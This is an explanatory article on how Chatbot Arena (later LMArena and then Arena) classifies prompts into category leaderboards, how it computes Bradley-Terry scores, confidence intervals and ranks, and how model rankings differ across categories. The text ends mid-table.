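# Chatbot Arena category leaderboards: how prompts are classified and what the rankings show

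## From one overall ranking to rankings by kind of prompt

Arena is a free website for comparing AI chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed language models and votes for the better one. The site's operators use the votes to compute a public ranking of models. LMSYS, a research group with members at Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego, opened the site in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. The site later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena.

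For most of its first year, Chatbot Arena had one main ranking that combined every kind of prompt. Since April 2024 it has also had category rankings, for example for coding questions, very long prompts or prompts in Chinese. A category ranking uses the same calculation as the overall ranking, as LMArena explained in a post on its image-reading leaderboard, but includes only conversations with a particular label.

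### From a prompt to a vote

Chatbot Arena calls each comparison a battle. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe it in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site draws two models and shows an empty text box with no suggested prompt, because the operators want users to ask whatever they really would. The two answers appear side by side. The user can vote for either one, press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models until one does better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, a rule that dates from LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Users compare answers instead of grading them because a crowd of strangers shares no grading standard.

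Chiang and colleagues designed the random draw to favour pairs of models for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. These tend to be models of similar strength.

Arena excludes some votes from the ranking. The early site dropped conversations that mentioned a model or company by name, since those votes were no longer blind. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records stricter filters from July 2025 on. A language model now looks for prompts meant to make a chatbot identify itself (under 4% of votes), and a separate step removes some copies of the most repeated prompts, which cuts about 10% of votes. In September 2025 Arena also began discarding votes from users whose voting looked statistically arbitrary.

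Since 12 May 2026, the rankings have also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats, 10% of which Arena turns into battles partway through. Arena measured two biases in these votes. Voters tend to favour the answer on the left, and they tend to favour a model from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both effects along with the scores to keep them from distorting the scores.

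### From votes to Arena scores

A raw win rate would be a poor measure, because a model that mostly meets weak opponents wins more. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength and lets the difference between two strengths fix the odds. If ξ stands for strength, the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξ_A − ξ_B)))

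The computer searches for the set of strengths under which the recorded votes are most probable. Only differences matter here: add the same number to every ξ and no prediction changes. That leaves the operators free to choose a scale, and they chose the one familiar from chess ratings. One unit of ξ becomes about 174 points (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10), a constant lifts all the numbers, and the result is the Arena score. On that scale the formula reads

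expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is the first model's score minus the second's. A gap of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and 400 points means 91%.

The gaps at the top are much smaller than that. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, the first-placed model scored 1527 and the seventh-placed model scored 1503. With a gap of 24 points, the leader is expected to win about 53 in 100 battles against the seventh model, since 1/(1 + 10^(−24/400)) is about 0.53.

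LMSYS's first tables used the Elo system as chess federations do, adjusting both ratings after each game, so the results depended partly on the order of the games. LMSYS announced the move to Bradley-Terry in *Chatbot Arena* (December 2023), an update on new models and the rating system. The new method treats a model's strength as fixed, so LMSYS stopped pooling the March and June versions of GPT-4 and gave each its own entry.

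A single rating per model cannot accurately predict the results of every pairing. In an early table from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023), GPT-4 was rated 119 points above GPT-3.5, which predicts a win rate of 66%, but it had won 79% of their battles that had a winner. Those were the older Elo ratings, based on only 13,000 votes across 13 models, so chance and the rating method both contributed to the mismatch. Still, a rating summarizes a model's results against all the others, and the model can do better or worse against a particular opponent than the rating gap implies.

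### Confidence intervals and ranks

The scores would differ slightly with more votes or different voters, so Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval around each one, the range of scores compatible with the votes at that level. For years it computed these intervals by bootstrapping, which meant recalculating the scores on many random resamples of the votes and looking at the spread. Chiang and colleagues had already come to prefer a direct formula after a simulation study, but the public leaderboard kept the bootstrap until 23 July 2025. Arena found that its replacement, also a direct formula, gave nearly identical intervals with much less computation. On the same day, Arena began giving less weight to very common kinds of battles so that heavily used models would not dominate the fit, and this widened the intervals.

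The intervals also determined the ranks. Under the rule in the 2024 paper, a model's rank is one plus the number of models that are statistically better than it, and "statistically better" means that the bottom of the other model's interval lies above the top of its own. An early table for prompts with images, which LMSYS (2024) published in June of that year, makes a good worked case:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank |
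|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1226 | 1219–1233 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1209 | 1203–1214 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1171 | 1165–1181 | 3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1167 | 1158–1177 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1084 | 1077–1092 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1079 | 1071–1085 | 5 |

GPT-4 Turbo ranks third because two models have confidence intervals entirely above its upper limit of 1177. Gemini 1.5 Pro has a higher score, but its interval overlaps GPT-4 Turbo's. The two models share third place, and no model ranks fourth.

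The rule guarantees that, with high probability, no model is ranked worse than its true rank, though some may well get a better rank. It can also place a new model with few votes above a model with a slightly higher score and a great many votes. The new model has a wide interval with a high upper limit, so fewer models count as better than it.

The rule may no longer govern the Rank column in 2026. It evidently did in July 2025, when Arena warned that wider intervals would produce more ties. A help page from Arena (2026), last updated on 17 March, describes Rank only as a model's position relative to the others. It describes a newer column, Rank Spread, as the range of possible ranks given the confidence intervals, but gives no formula for either column. A spread can be derived from the rule in the 2024 paper, which gives the best rank compatible with the votes. Reversing its comparison of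 upper and lower limits gives the worst. Rank Spread is the safer column to use in 2026 because it shows the uncertainty, whatever rule produces Rank.

### What one ranking averages over

Even with careful statistics, the overall ranking only measures which model Arena's visitors prefer on whatever they happen to ask. In January 2024, about 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. The average conversation had 1.3 turns, so most people asked one thing and voted. In their slides for the ICML machine-learning conference later that year, Chiang and colleagues reported that coding accounted for 280,000 of 1.5 million votes, or 19%.

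A mixture like that can hide a large difference. Suppose that model A beats model B in 60% of coding battles and 48% of all others. With coding at 19% of the total, A wins 50.3% overall. On the Arena scale, A leads by about 70 points in coding and trails by 14 elsewhere, but its overall lead is only 2 points. A programmer who consulted only the overall ranking would conclude that the choice of model made no difference.

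In the essay *ChatBotArena*, Lambert (2024), a researcher who works on fine-tuning language models, considered the overall ranking from the perspective of people who build products. He found it hard to interpret and of little use for improving a model. In the released conversations, he saw sensible Python questions alongside a user who asked about quotas for women in management and then whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Many prompts just asked the model what it was, which does little to separate a good model from a better one. Even the largest topics each made up 1% of the data or less. He concluded that very few organisations need what the overall ranking measures. That may go too far, since a company with a general-purpose chatbot does want to know what a general crowd prefers, but he is plainly right about a bank choosing a model to summarise contracts.

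The mix of prompts also changes over time. Arena's post on the creative-writing category, *Definitions, Methods, and Insights*, reported that the shares of coding, mathematics and other demanding prompts had risen since the launch, and that hard prompts grew more common during the school year, perhaps because of homework. The battles that Arena now takes from ordinary chats also shift the mix towards longer and harder prompts. Two models can therefore swap places in the overall ranking even if neither model has changed and users' opinions of both are the same.

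### The first categories, April 2024

LMSYS had seen the problem within weeks of opening the Arena. On 10 May 2023 it split the votes into English and non-English and computed a ranking for each. Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley, did worse in the non-English ranking, while ChatGLM-6B, a bilingual model from Tsinghua University in Beijing, did better. LMSYS attributed this to the models' training data, and said it would go beyond "a single, monolithic leaderboard" and rank models in areas such as writing, coding and reasoning.

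That took eleven months. The launch is recorded in the leaderboard's code on the hosting site Hugging Face, where LMSYS member lisabdunlap posted a change called *per_task_results*. It added a category menu and a banner, dated 11 April 2024, that began with "NEW!" and invited visitors to try the menu. The page history confirms the date, showing that lisabdunlap opened the change on 31 March and LMSYS merged it on 11 April.

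Besides the overall ranking, the menu had seven entries: Coding, Longer Query (prompts of at least 500 tokens, the word fragments that models process), English, Chinese, French, Exclude Ties and Exclude Short. The last two are filters more than kinds of task. A category table listed only models with more than 500 battles in the category and more than 2,000 overall. An extra column showed in green or red how many places each model had gained or lost compared with the overall ranking.

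The category menu did not yet include multi-turn conversations. Lambert's list of 8 May also lacks them, though it has one new entry, Exclude Refusals. He urged LMSYS to encourage longer conversations. The menu included multi-turn conversations by the time of the creative-writing post in the autumn.

Journalists reported on the new rankings immediately. On 12 April, The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024) reported that different models led the overall and Longer Query rankings. ZDNET's *GPT-4 Turbo reclaims the 'best AI model' crown from Anthropic's Claude 3* cited the overall, coding and English results as of 13 April.

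### Categories since then

The list has grown steadily, while the platform changed hands and names around it.

- 17 May 2024: LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) added a ranking for demanding prompts, about 20% of a sample of one million.
- 29 August 2024: the team published a first analysis with style control, a statistical adjustment for answer length and formatting. The ranking changed, LMArena reported.
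- 20 September 2024: LMSYS (2024) announced that Chatbot Arena would leave the research group for a site of its own, to gain independence.
- Late October 2024: creative writing joined a menu that by then also had mathematics and instruction-following.
- 5 November 2025: Arena introduced Expert, a category for the most difficult prompts, and eight occupational categories.
- January 2026: LMArena became Arena.
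- 26 February 2026: Arena divided its separate web-development leaderboard into HTML, for single-page work, and React, for applications made of many files. Seven web-development categories also date from 2026.
- August 2026: task categories arrived on the leaderboard for AI agents, which Arena had opened on 4 June.

The changelog has no entry for the seven web-development categories or for the agent task categories, so their dates are less exact than the others.

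When Arena launched its Expert category, it reported that about a third of all prompts were in the hard category, up from 20% in May 2024. Users may be writing harder prompts, or the labelling may have changed, but the two figures alone don't show why the share rose. Expert was meant to be much narrower and included 5.5% of prompts.

Arena now uses the same votes to rank text models by difficulty (Expert and hard prompts), task (coding, mathematics, instruction-following and creative writing), form of conversation (multi-turn and longer queries), language and occupation. Filters can leave out refusals or very short prompts. The occupational categories cover software and IT; writing, literature and language; the sciences; entertainment, sports and media; business and finance; mathematical work; law and government; and medicine and healthcare. This list is drawn from Arena's successive announcements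 because the March 2026 help page mentions only Expert and the occupations, as examples. The changelog records no removal of a text category since July 2025.

The help page's description of Expert as covering prompts "created by expert contributors" is misleading. Arena writes in its changelog that the prompts come from ordinary users and are labeled Expert for their specificity and the depth of reasoning they require. Nobody checks whether those users are experts.

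## How a prompt is put into a category

Software assigns all of these labels. By autumn 2024 the site had collected more than 2 million prompts, too many to sort by hand. Li, Chiang and colleagues described two ways of automating the work in *Chatbot Arena Categories*. A simple rule identifies the prompts in categories based on visible features, such as length or language. For categories that take some understanding to recognize, such as creative writing, a language model reads each prompt and compares it with a checklist.

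A message can get several tags or none, as LMArena explained when it added categories for prompts with images. The table lists the main text categories and their shares of new conversations between late May and late July 2025, taken from LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. The shares add up to 134%, so many prompts must have more than one tag.

| Category | What puts a battle in it | Share |
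|---|---|---|
| Longer query | A prompt of more than 500 tokens | 13.5% |
| Multi-turn | More than one turn of conversation | 17.8% |
| Coding | Code blocks, names of programming languages, commands | 25.8% |
| Hard prompts | At least six of seven signs of difficulty | 37.3% |
| Instruction-following | Precise instructions, often about the form of the answer | 21.0% |
| Mathematics | A problem that requires calculation or deduction | 6.9% |
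| Creative writing | A task that calls for originality or artistic expression | 11.7% |

### Simple rules

The length rule only counts tokens, and it picked out about 10% of prompts in 2024. A related filter finds prompts of fewer than five tokens, such as "Hello". Polyglot, an open-source language-detection library, tags each prompt with the language it is written in, so an English request for a poem in Japanese counts as English.

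The Exclude Refusal filter removes battles in which at least one model declined to answer. It detects refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I can't assist", so it can miss refusals that use less common wording.

The coding rule searches for a longer list of patterns: blocks of code, the names and keywords of programming languages, and typical commands. The category therefore includes anything to do with code, from one faulty line to a request for a whole website. It also used to include text that only looked like code, such as markdown (the symbols that mark headings and lists in plain text). In October 2025, Arena tightened the rule and applied it to old battles as well, which made the category smaller.

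The rule may also miss some programming questions, since people can discuss software without showing any code. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), an independent analysis that sorted LMArena prompts into 400 clusters by topic, put programming and software development at about 30% of the total. The rule matched 25.8% even before Arena tightened it, though the samples may differ.

### Checklists read by a language model

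The checklist for hard prompts came from Arena-Hard, a method that LMSYS had developed a few weeks earlier to pick good benchmark questions out of the site's data. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, compared more than 1 million prompts with seven criteria:

- Specificity: the prompt asks for a specific output.
- Domain knowledge: it covers one or more specific fields.
- Complexity: it has several levels of reasoning, components or variables.
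- Problem-solving: the model has to work out a solution.
- Creativity: the approach takes some invention.
- Technical accuracy: the answer has to be technically correct.
- Real-world application: the question relates to practical use.

A prompt's hardness score is the number of criteria it meets, and a score of six or seven puts it in the category. About 20% of the prompts qualified. Llama judged only the prompts, and users' votes still decided how the models ranked. These are some of LMSYS's own examples:

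| Prompt | Criteria met | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "what is cake" | Real-world application | 1 |
| Ten sentences that end with the word "apple" | Specificity, creativity, real-world application | 3 |
| A recipe for a nutrient solution to grow lettuce at home | All except creativity | 6 |
| A Python script whose lines rhyme in pairs when read aloud | All seven | 7 |

Fewer prompts met the problem-solving and complexity criteria than the other five. A hard prompt must meet at least six of the seven criteria, so it must meet at least one of these two, which excludes many prompts that are merely specific and practical. But the score counts the criteria a prompt meets, not how often models fail at it. A standard calculus integral scores six, although its solution is in many textbooks. Li and colleagues' examples of hard prompts include a question about the best temperature for a windowless office.

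For mathematics, the checklist specifies that a prompt must require the model to apply mathematics, not just talk about it. "Explain what a derivative is" is therefore excluded, while a request to differentiate a particular polynomial qualifies. The examples range widely in difficulty, from finding the derivative of a distance between two probability distributions to working out when to get up for a 6:30 flight.

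The creative-writing checklist includes imagination, emotional or artistic expression, a personal perspective, and writing that goes beyond reporting facts. A sarcastic thank-you email counts as creative writing, though an ordinary one doesn't. Jokes, explanations of memes, and philosophical questions that can't be settled by checking facts also count.

Instruction-following is harder to separate from other skills. "Write about dogs" is too loose to qualify. Li and colleagues had in mind prompts like a request for three paragraphs about dogs, with exactly five adjectives in each and a list at the end. Yet one of their examples is a puzzle about where a ball ends up after someone turns over the cup that held it. The user asks for the answer in a fixed format, which is easy to provide, and a voter would presumably care more about whether the model gave the correct location.

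Only the hard-prompt category has a published numerical threshold. The others require a prompt to satisfy "enough" of the checklist and leave that judgment to the language model.

### Checking the classifier with Label Bench

A classifier is a program that assigns tags, either by rule or with a language model. Label Bench is Li and colleagues' four-step procedure for building and checking a classifier.

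1. The researchers turn the checklist into instructions for a language model and try them out by hand.
2. They draw a random sample of 2,000 to 5,000 battles and have one or more strong language models label it. These become the reference labels, which people can spot-check.
3. A smaller, open model labels the same battles without writing out its reasoning, which saves time. The researchers compare its labels with the reference and revise until the two agree well.
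4. The best combination of model and instructions labels the whole dataset.

Precision and recall matter in the third step. Precision is the share of tagged prompts that belong in the category according to the reference labels. Recall is the share of prompts belonging in the category that the classifier tags. For creative writing, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a precision of 66.7% and a recall of 96.6%, and it agreed with the reference labels on 96.1% of all prompts.

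The last figure sounds excellent, but it mostly reflects how rare creative prompts are. Their share, p, follows from the three numbers. The classifier misses 3.4% of creative prompts, or 0.034p. It finds 0.966p, and since one tag in three is wrong, it also tags about 0.483p by mistake. These errors have to add up to the 3.9% of prompts on which the classifier and the reference disagree:

0.034p + 0.483p = 0.039, so p ≈ 0.075

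Of 1,000 prompts, about 75 are creative. The classifier tags 109 as creative, 73 correctly and 36 incorrectly. A classifier that never tagged anything would agree with the reference on more than 92% of prompts.

The wrong tags distort the ranking by mixing in votes on other kinds of prompt. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of battles on truly creative prompts and 50% of battles on the others. If one tag in three is wrong, A's win rate in the category is 56.7%, and its lead on the Arena scale shrinks from 70 points to 47. Low recall leaves the category with fewer votes, which widens the confidence intervals, but it shifts the scores only if the missing prompts would have favoured different models from the prompts that were found.

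These figures assume that the reference labels are correct. The labels came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that wrote out its reasoning before deciding, so the 66.7% measures the classifier's agreement with another language model. If those labels were too strict, some of the 36 prompts counted as wrong were in fact creative. The team also cross-checked the classifier against labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

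### How a new classifier changed the categories

In 2025, LMArena replaced Llama with DeepSeek-V3-0324, an open Chinese model. It compared both models' labels with new reference labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Pro and GPT-4.5. A prompt counted as part of a category if at least two of these four models put it there.

| Category | Precision, Llama | Precision, DeepSeek | Recall, Llama | Recall, DeepSeek |
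|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 56.6% | 88.6% | 88.6% | 69.8% |
| Hard prompts | 77.2% | 79.1% | 48.7% | 59.9% |
| Mathematics | 79.8% | 83.2% | 89.6% | 89.8% |
| Creative writing | 83.8% | 87.6% | 81.9% | 85.6% |

Llama's precision for creative writing was 83.8% here, compared with 66.7% the year before. The samples were different, and perhaps the version of Llama was too. The reference labels probably also raised the figure, because a two-two split among the four models counted as a yes, which made a tag more likely to be marked correct. At DeepSeek's 87.6% precision, the 70-point lead in the example would shrink only to about 62 points.

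Instruction-following changed most in the switch from Llama to DeepSeek. Applying the arithmetic above to LMArena's figures gives a true share of about 18% in the test sample. Llama tagged about 28% of those prompts and DeepSeek 14%, so the switch alone halved the category. LMArena attributes most of the drop in the category's share on the site to this switch. The drop appears in a chart of shares over time, so the older prompts evidently kept their Llama tags. An instruction-following ranking that pooled both periods would have mixed prompts tagged under a loose definition with prompts tagged under a strict one.

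DeepSeek still missed 40% of the hard prompts. It tagged about 31% of the sample as hard, compared with 26% for Llama, which helps explain why the hard category has grown since 2024. Switching from Llama to DeepSeek would enlarge the category by about a fifth, from the original 20% of prompts to about 24%. The share in mid-2025 was 37%, so the prompts themselves have probably become more demanding as well.

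### When the answers affect the category

Some of the simple rules have a subtler fault that Label Bench can't reveal. The coding rule looks for code blocks in the answers as well as in the prompt, so a battle can enter the category because one model wrote code that nobody asked for. The tag is accurate in a sense, since the conversation does contain code, but the comparison between models is no longer quite fair.

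Suppose a user asks how to remove duplicate names from a spreadsheet. One model explains which menu to open, and the other, model A, writes a Python script. Say A wins 600 of 1,000 battles on real coding requests. Another 200 battles enter the category only because A wrote a script, and A wins just 60 of them because most of these users wanted menu instructions. A therefore wins 660 of the 1,200 battles in the category, or 55%, compared with 60% on real coding requests. A rival that gives plain instructions does not bring such battles into the category. If the category depended only on the prompt, the models' responses could not affect which battles it contained.

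The refusal filter depends on the answers by design. A model that refuses one prompt in ten, loses all those battles and wins 55% of the rest has a win rate of 49.5% overall and 55% after filtering. The filtered rate is useful to someone who wants to know how good the model is when it answers. But the filter also removes wins that its opponents earned by answering, and a model that gives vague, evasive answers keeps all of its losses.

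Multi-turn conversations are subject to a similar selection effect. A user who sees a clear winner after one exchange can vote and leave, so longer conversations probably include more battles that started out close.

Since the site's redesign in May 2025, users can continue a conversation after voting, with two newly drawn models. Both models receive the previous winner's answer in the conversation. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each model instead receives the earlier answer from its own side. About 30% of votes in LMArena's 2025 data came from these later rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse in the second round than in the first, but the decline was much smaller when the earlier answer came from another Gemini model. Its results in long conversations therefore depended partly on which model had started them.

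### Categories found by clustering

Clustering software groups prompts with similar content, and researchers then decide which groups make sensible categories. Unlike a checklist, this does not require somebody to think of a skill first. LMArena had tried this kind of topic modelling on 100,000 text conversations in *Arena Explorer*, as an alternative to categories defined by hand.

Arena used clustering to divide up its web-development leaderboard in 2026. It analysed more than 250,000 prompts from five months, looked for recurring tasks, and revised the groups with four aims in mind. People should understand each category, the set should cover most of what users do, every category should have enough battles for a reliable ranking, and the boundaries should mark real differences in the task. The result was seven categories:

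- Reference-based design: sites or apps modelled on a known one, such as a Windows 95 desktop.
- Brand, marketing and informational websites: landing pages, portfolios and blogs.
- Data and analytics applications: dashboards, trackers and internal tools.
- Consumer product and platform applications: shops, chat apps and booking services.
- Gaming: browser games, for example chess.
- Simulations: models of a system whose inputs the user can change, such as a physics demonstration.
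- Content creation and editing tools: logo makers, image editors and the like.

Reference-based design is the largest category, at about 29% of prompts, and simulations account for about 15%. The categories overlap because "reference-based" describes how the user specified the task, while the other labels describe what the model has to build. For example, a dashboard copied from a well-known product belongs in two categories.

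Researchers have to decide which clusters should become categories. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, some clusters consisted of highly repetitive prompts, which reflect the site's traffic more than a skill. A classifier then has to tag each prompt. Arena's description of the web-development taxonomy gives no precision or recall for those tags, so we don't know what share of the prompts in each category don't belong there.

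### Expert and occupational tags

Expert prompts also come from the general pool, although LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, published a month after the category's launch, describes them as the hardest prompts "from expert users". The help page gives a similar impression.

For his talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Peter Gostev of Arena (2026) started with nearly 6 million user prompts, selected the expert tasks, and kept only battles between the top 25 models. That left about 40,000 prompts, which he divided by field. Arena infers expertise from the prompt, so a student who pastes in a graduate exam question can count as an expert, and a surgeon who asks something simple won't. Arena has released 5,000 of the expert conversations, so readers can judge the selection.

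Arena similarly assigns occupations by mapping prompts to fields of work. In a study of its own chat application, Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, instead took each user's most recent job title from their résumé and had a language model sort the titles into 12 professions. A nurse who wants help with a Python script would count under healthcare in that study and probably under software on Arena. Arena's medicine and healthcare ranking covers medical questions from anyone, including patients.

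## Computing and reading a category ranking

Once the battles have tags, Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model again to only the battles with a given tag. A language model's creative-writing score therefore depends only on creative-writing battles.

### Comparing scores between categories

Votes determine only the gaps between models, and each category's scores are fitted separately, so scores from two categories have no common zero point and can't be compared directly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1527 in the overall ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November and 1549 in the software and IT category, but this doesn't show that it is better at software than at other things. IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, a far weaker model, also scored higher in software than overall, by 47 points.

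Gaps to a fixed model, called an anchor, are easier to compare across categories. Meta's Muse Wonder trailed Carbon by 15 points overall, 4 in software and 30 in creative writing. When LMSYS compared hard English prompts with all English prompts in May 2024, it used GPT-4-0314 as the anchor in one chart and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, in another. A second anchor is a sensible check because the gap also changes if the anchor is unusually good or bad in the category.

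Ranks do not depend on an anchor, but they exaggerate differences between models with similar scores. The models ranked ninth and fifteenth in the software ranking were only 7 points apart.

### Fewer votes, wider margins

A margin shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so a category's margins are wider than the overall ones:

category margin ≈ overall margin × √(overall votes / category votes)

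A model whose overall score has a margin of error of ±5 would have a margin near ±16 in a category with a tenth of its votes, since 5 × √10 is 15.8. In November 2026, the software category had 33% of all text votes and creative writing had 16%. If the model's own votes divided in those proportions, its margin would be about ±9 in software and ±12 in creative writing.

The creative-writing ranking that Arena (2026) published on 3 March lists a margin and a vote count for each of 318 models. These are five of its rows:

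| Rank | Score | Votes | Rank Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1487 ± 18 | 1,144 | 1–8 |
| 7 | 1461 ± 9 | 4,505 | 2–14 |
| 9 | 1456 ± 23 | 694 | 1–29 |
| 10 | 1449 ± 6 | 13,181 | 5–20 |
| 72 | 1377 ± 33 | 273 | 25–116 |

The seventh model had about four times as many votes as the first and half the margin of error, as the formula predicts. The ninth and tenth models were 7 points apart, but the ninth could still have been first, given the votes.

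These rows also show how Arena computed its two rank columns. Rank ran from 1 to 318 without ties, so it was the order of the scores. Rank Spread applied the 2024 paper's overlap rule in both directions. No rival's interval lay entirely above the ninth model's upper bound of 1479, and 28 rivals had intervals that reached its lower bound of 1433 or higher, so its spread was 1 to 29.

In a category with few votes, ranking first can be very weak evidence that a model is the best. The French ranking in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had 52,096 votes for 178 models on 21 December. A Baidu model ranked first with a score of 1503 ± 47, but it had only 179 votes and a rank spread of 1 to 38. Margins also change in larger categories. In creative writing, the leader's margin fell from 9 points on 20 November 2026 to 4 points two days later, according to Arena.

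When margins are this wide, the overall ranking can be the better guide to the category. Suppose model A leads model B by 20 points overall, with a margin of 7 on that gap, but trails by 10 in French, with a margin of 50. The French votes are compatible with a 40-point lead for A, so they give a French speaker little reason to switch to B.

### Models that change places

When the first category rankings came out in April 2024, The Decoder reported that GPT-4 Turbo led overall while Claude 3 Opus led on longer queries.

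A month later, prompt difficulty also turned out to affect rankings. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, was about level with GPT-4-0314 on English prompts but fell well behind it on hard ones. The larger Llama 3 70B also did worse on hard prompts. In LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?*, it won between 48% and 51% of its decided battles against each of five leading models. On a sample of 1,000 battles scored for difficulty, its win rate dropped from 50% or more on the easiest prompts to roughly 40% on the hardest. Its win rate was highest on open-ended creative questions, at around 60%.

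In the same analysis, Llama 3's win rate was highest in data processing, but that category had only 19 battles. With so few battles, the margin of error for a win rate near 50% is about 22 percentage points either way, and LMSYS rightly called the result inconclusive.

In autumn 2024, Arena found that OpenAI's o1-mini was strong in maths and on hard prompts but weak in creative writing, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was strong in creative writing but weak in coding. Both patterns were still visible in November 2026. o1-mini ranked 248th overall, 242nd in software and 273rd in creative writing, and Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked 228th overall, 259th in software and 179th in creative writing. The 2026 rankings presumably rest largely on the same votes as the 2024 finding, so they don't independently confirm it.

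The newest models differ in similar ways. This table combines the three rankings of 22 November 2026, with creative writing from Arena's page for that category:

| Model | Overall | Creative writing | Software and IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st (1527) | 4th (1518) | 1st (1549) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2nd (1520) | 2nd (1521) | 2nd (1548) |
| Muse Wonder | 4th (1512) | 12th (1488) | 3rd (1545) |
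| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th (1507) | 3rd (1518) | 9th (1534) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8th (1502) | 1st (1525) | below 15th |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 went from eighth overall to first in creative writing, and Muse Wonder went from fourth to twelfth. The change in expected wins is smaller. Fable 5.2 should beat Muse Wonder in about 49 of 100 battles overall and 55 of 100 in creative writing.

Fable 5.2 led Argon in creative writing by only 4 points, and every model in the March table had a margin of error of at least 6, so first place was probably undecided. Its 37-point lead over Muse Wonder is more certain, because even if both models had margins of error of 18, the margin of error on the gap between them would be about 25.

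Model rankings also vary across narrower tasks within one field. Among web-development models in 2026, Arena reported that GPT-5.5 High did especially well at simulations and games, and Meta's Muse Spark at marketing sites and consumer products.

### How much do the rankings differ?

In 2024, Arena used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how similar its category rankings were. This is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The coding, maths and hard-prompt rankings were more similar to one another than to the creative-writing ranking, and the instruction-following ranking was the most similar to the overall ranking. Among languages, the Chinese ranking was most similar to the Japanese one. Arena described all the correlations between task categories as relatively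 high and the differences as fairly small.

Two rankings can correlate highly over a whole leaderboard and still order the top models differently. In November 2026 the same five old models, including Meta's original LLaMA 13B, filled the last five places in the overall, creative-writing and software rankings. Because the rankings agree that these models are worse than modern ones, including them raises the correlation. For the overall top ten alone, Spearman's correlation (the ordinary correlation, computed on ranks) between the overall and creative-writing orders was 0.37. Some of that disagreement is noise, because the ten models were within 26 points of each other overall.

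*Who Defines "Best"?* found larger differences than Arena had. Its researchers, at Yonsei University in South Korea, used 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. They grouped their 400 topic clusters into 53 broader categories and compared the model ranking in each with the overall ranking. They ranked models by win rate instead of Bradley-Terry score, leaving out ties and adjusting for small samples.

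The three categories with Spearman correlations above 0.93 were applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. The lowest correlations were 0.76 for simple queries, 0.70 for web frontend, and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, an open Chinese model, was 19th overall and first in maths, with 138 wins and 30 losses.

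Noise alone would lower these correlations, even if every category had the same true order. An average category has about 2,560 votes. Each vote involves two of the 53 models, so a typical model has about 97 battles in the category, or 70 without ties. Its measured win rate then has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected correlation is roughly

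10 / √(10² + 6²) ≈ 0.86

With a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation is 0.93. Noise alone would lower it to 0.60 only if a typical model had just 6 to 14 decided battles in the category. So noise probably explains part of the drop in data processing, but it is unlikely to explain all of it unless that category is tiny. Computing the same correlation on random samples of votes, each as large as the category, would test this.

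The rise of three Claude models together is also hard to attribute to chance, because random variation does not systematically favour one company. However, the researchers chose this category because it was the most unusual of 53. They then used a language model to explain why users had preferred Claude's answers, and it cited correct, precise handling of structured data. This explanation is plausible, but the voters did not give it themselves.

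The researchers compared each model's win rate inside a category with its win rate elsewhere and expressed the difference as a z-score, the number of standard errors from zero. A z-score of 2, normally notable, is not notable here because 53 models in 53 categories make 2,809 comparisons, and the 400 fine clusters add another 21,200. The Bonferroni correction, which is strict, divides the usual 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. This raises the threshold to about 4.3 for the broad categories and 4.7 for the fine clusters.

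MiniMax-M1's scores in maths (above 8) and algebra (5.43, with 95% of battles won) pass easily. Its score of 4.16 in advanced number theory does not pass, because chance alone would produce about 0.7 results at least that extreme among 21,200 comparisons. This result is still believable given the model's general strength in maths, but it would be weak evidence by itself.

### Estimating the effect of each tag

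Because tags overlap, a coding ranking also reflects whatever else coding prompts have in common, such as complexity. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, used a regression to separate the tags. They worked with the same release of votes as the Yonsei team, but with ten models. Their ten tags were code, creative writing, maths and the seven criteria for hard prompts. In their version of the Bradley-Terry model,

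strength on a prompt = the model's base strength + its adjustment for each of the prompt's tags

Unlike refitting on a subset, the regression uses prompts with and without each tag at the same time. Its code ranking applies to prompts whose only tag is code, whereas Arena's coding category averages over all coding prompts, whatever other features they have. The regression is limited by its assumption that a tag changes a model's strength by the same amount regardless of the other tags.

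These are three of the ten models, with estimated ranks and 95% intervals:

| Model | Code | Creative writing | Maths | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 2 (1–6) | 2 (1–7) | 1 (1–1) |
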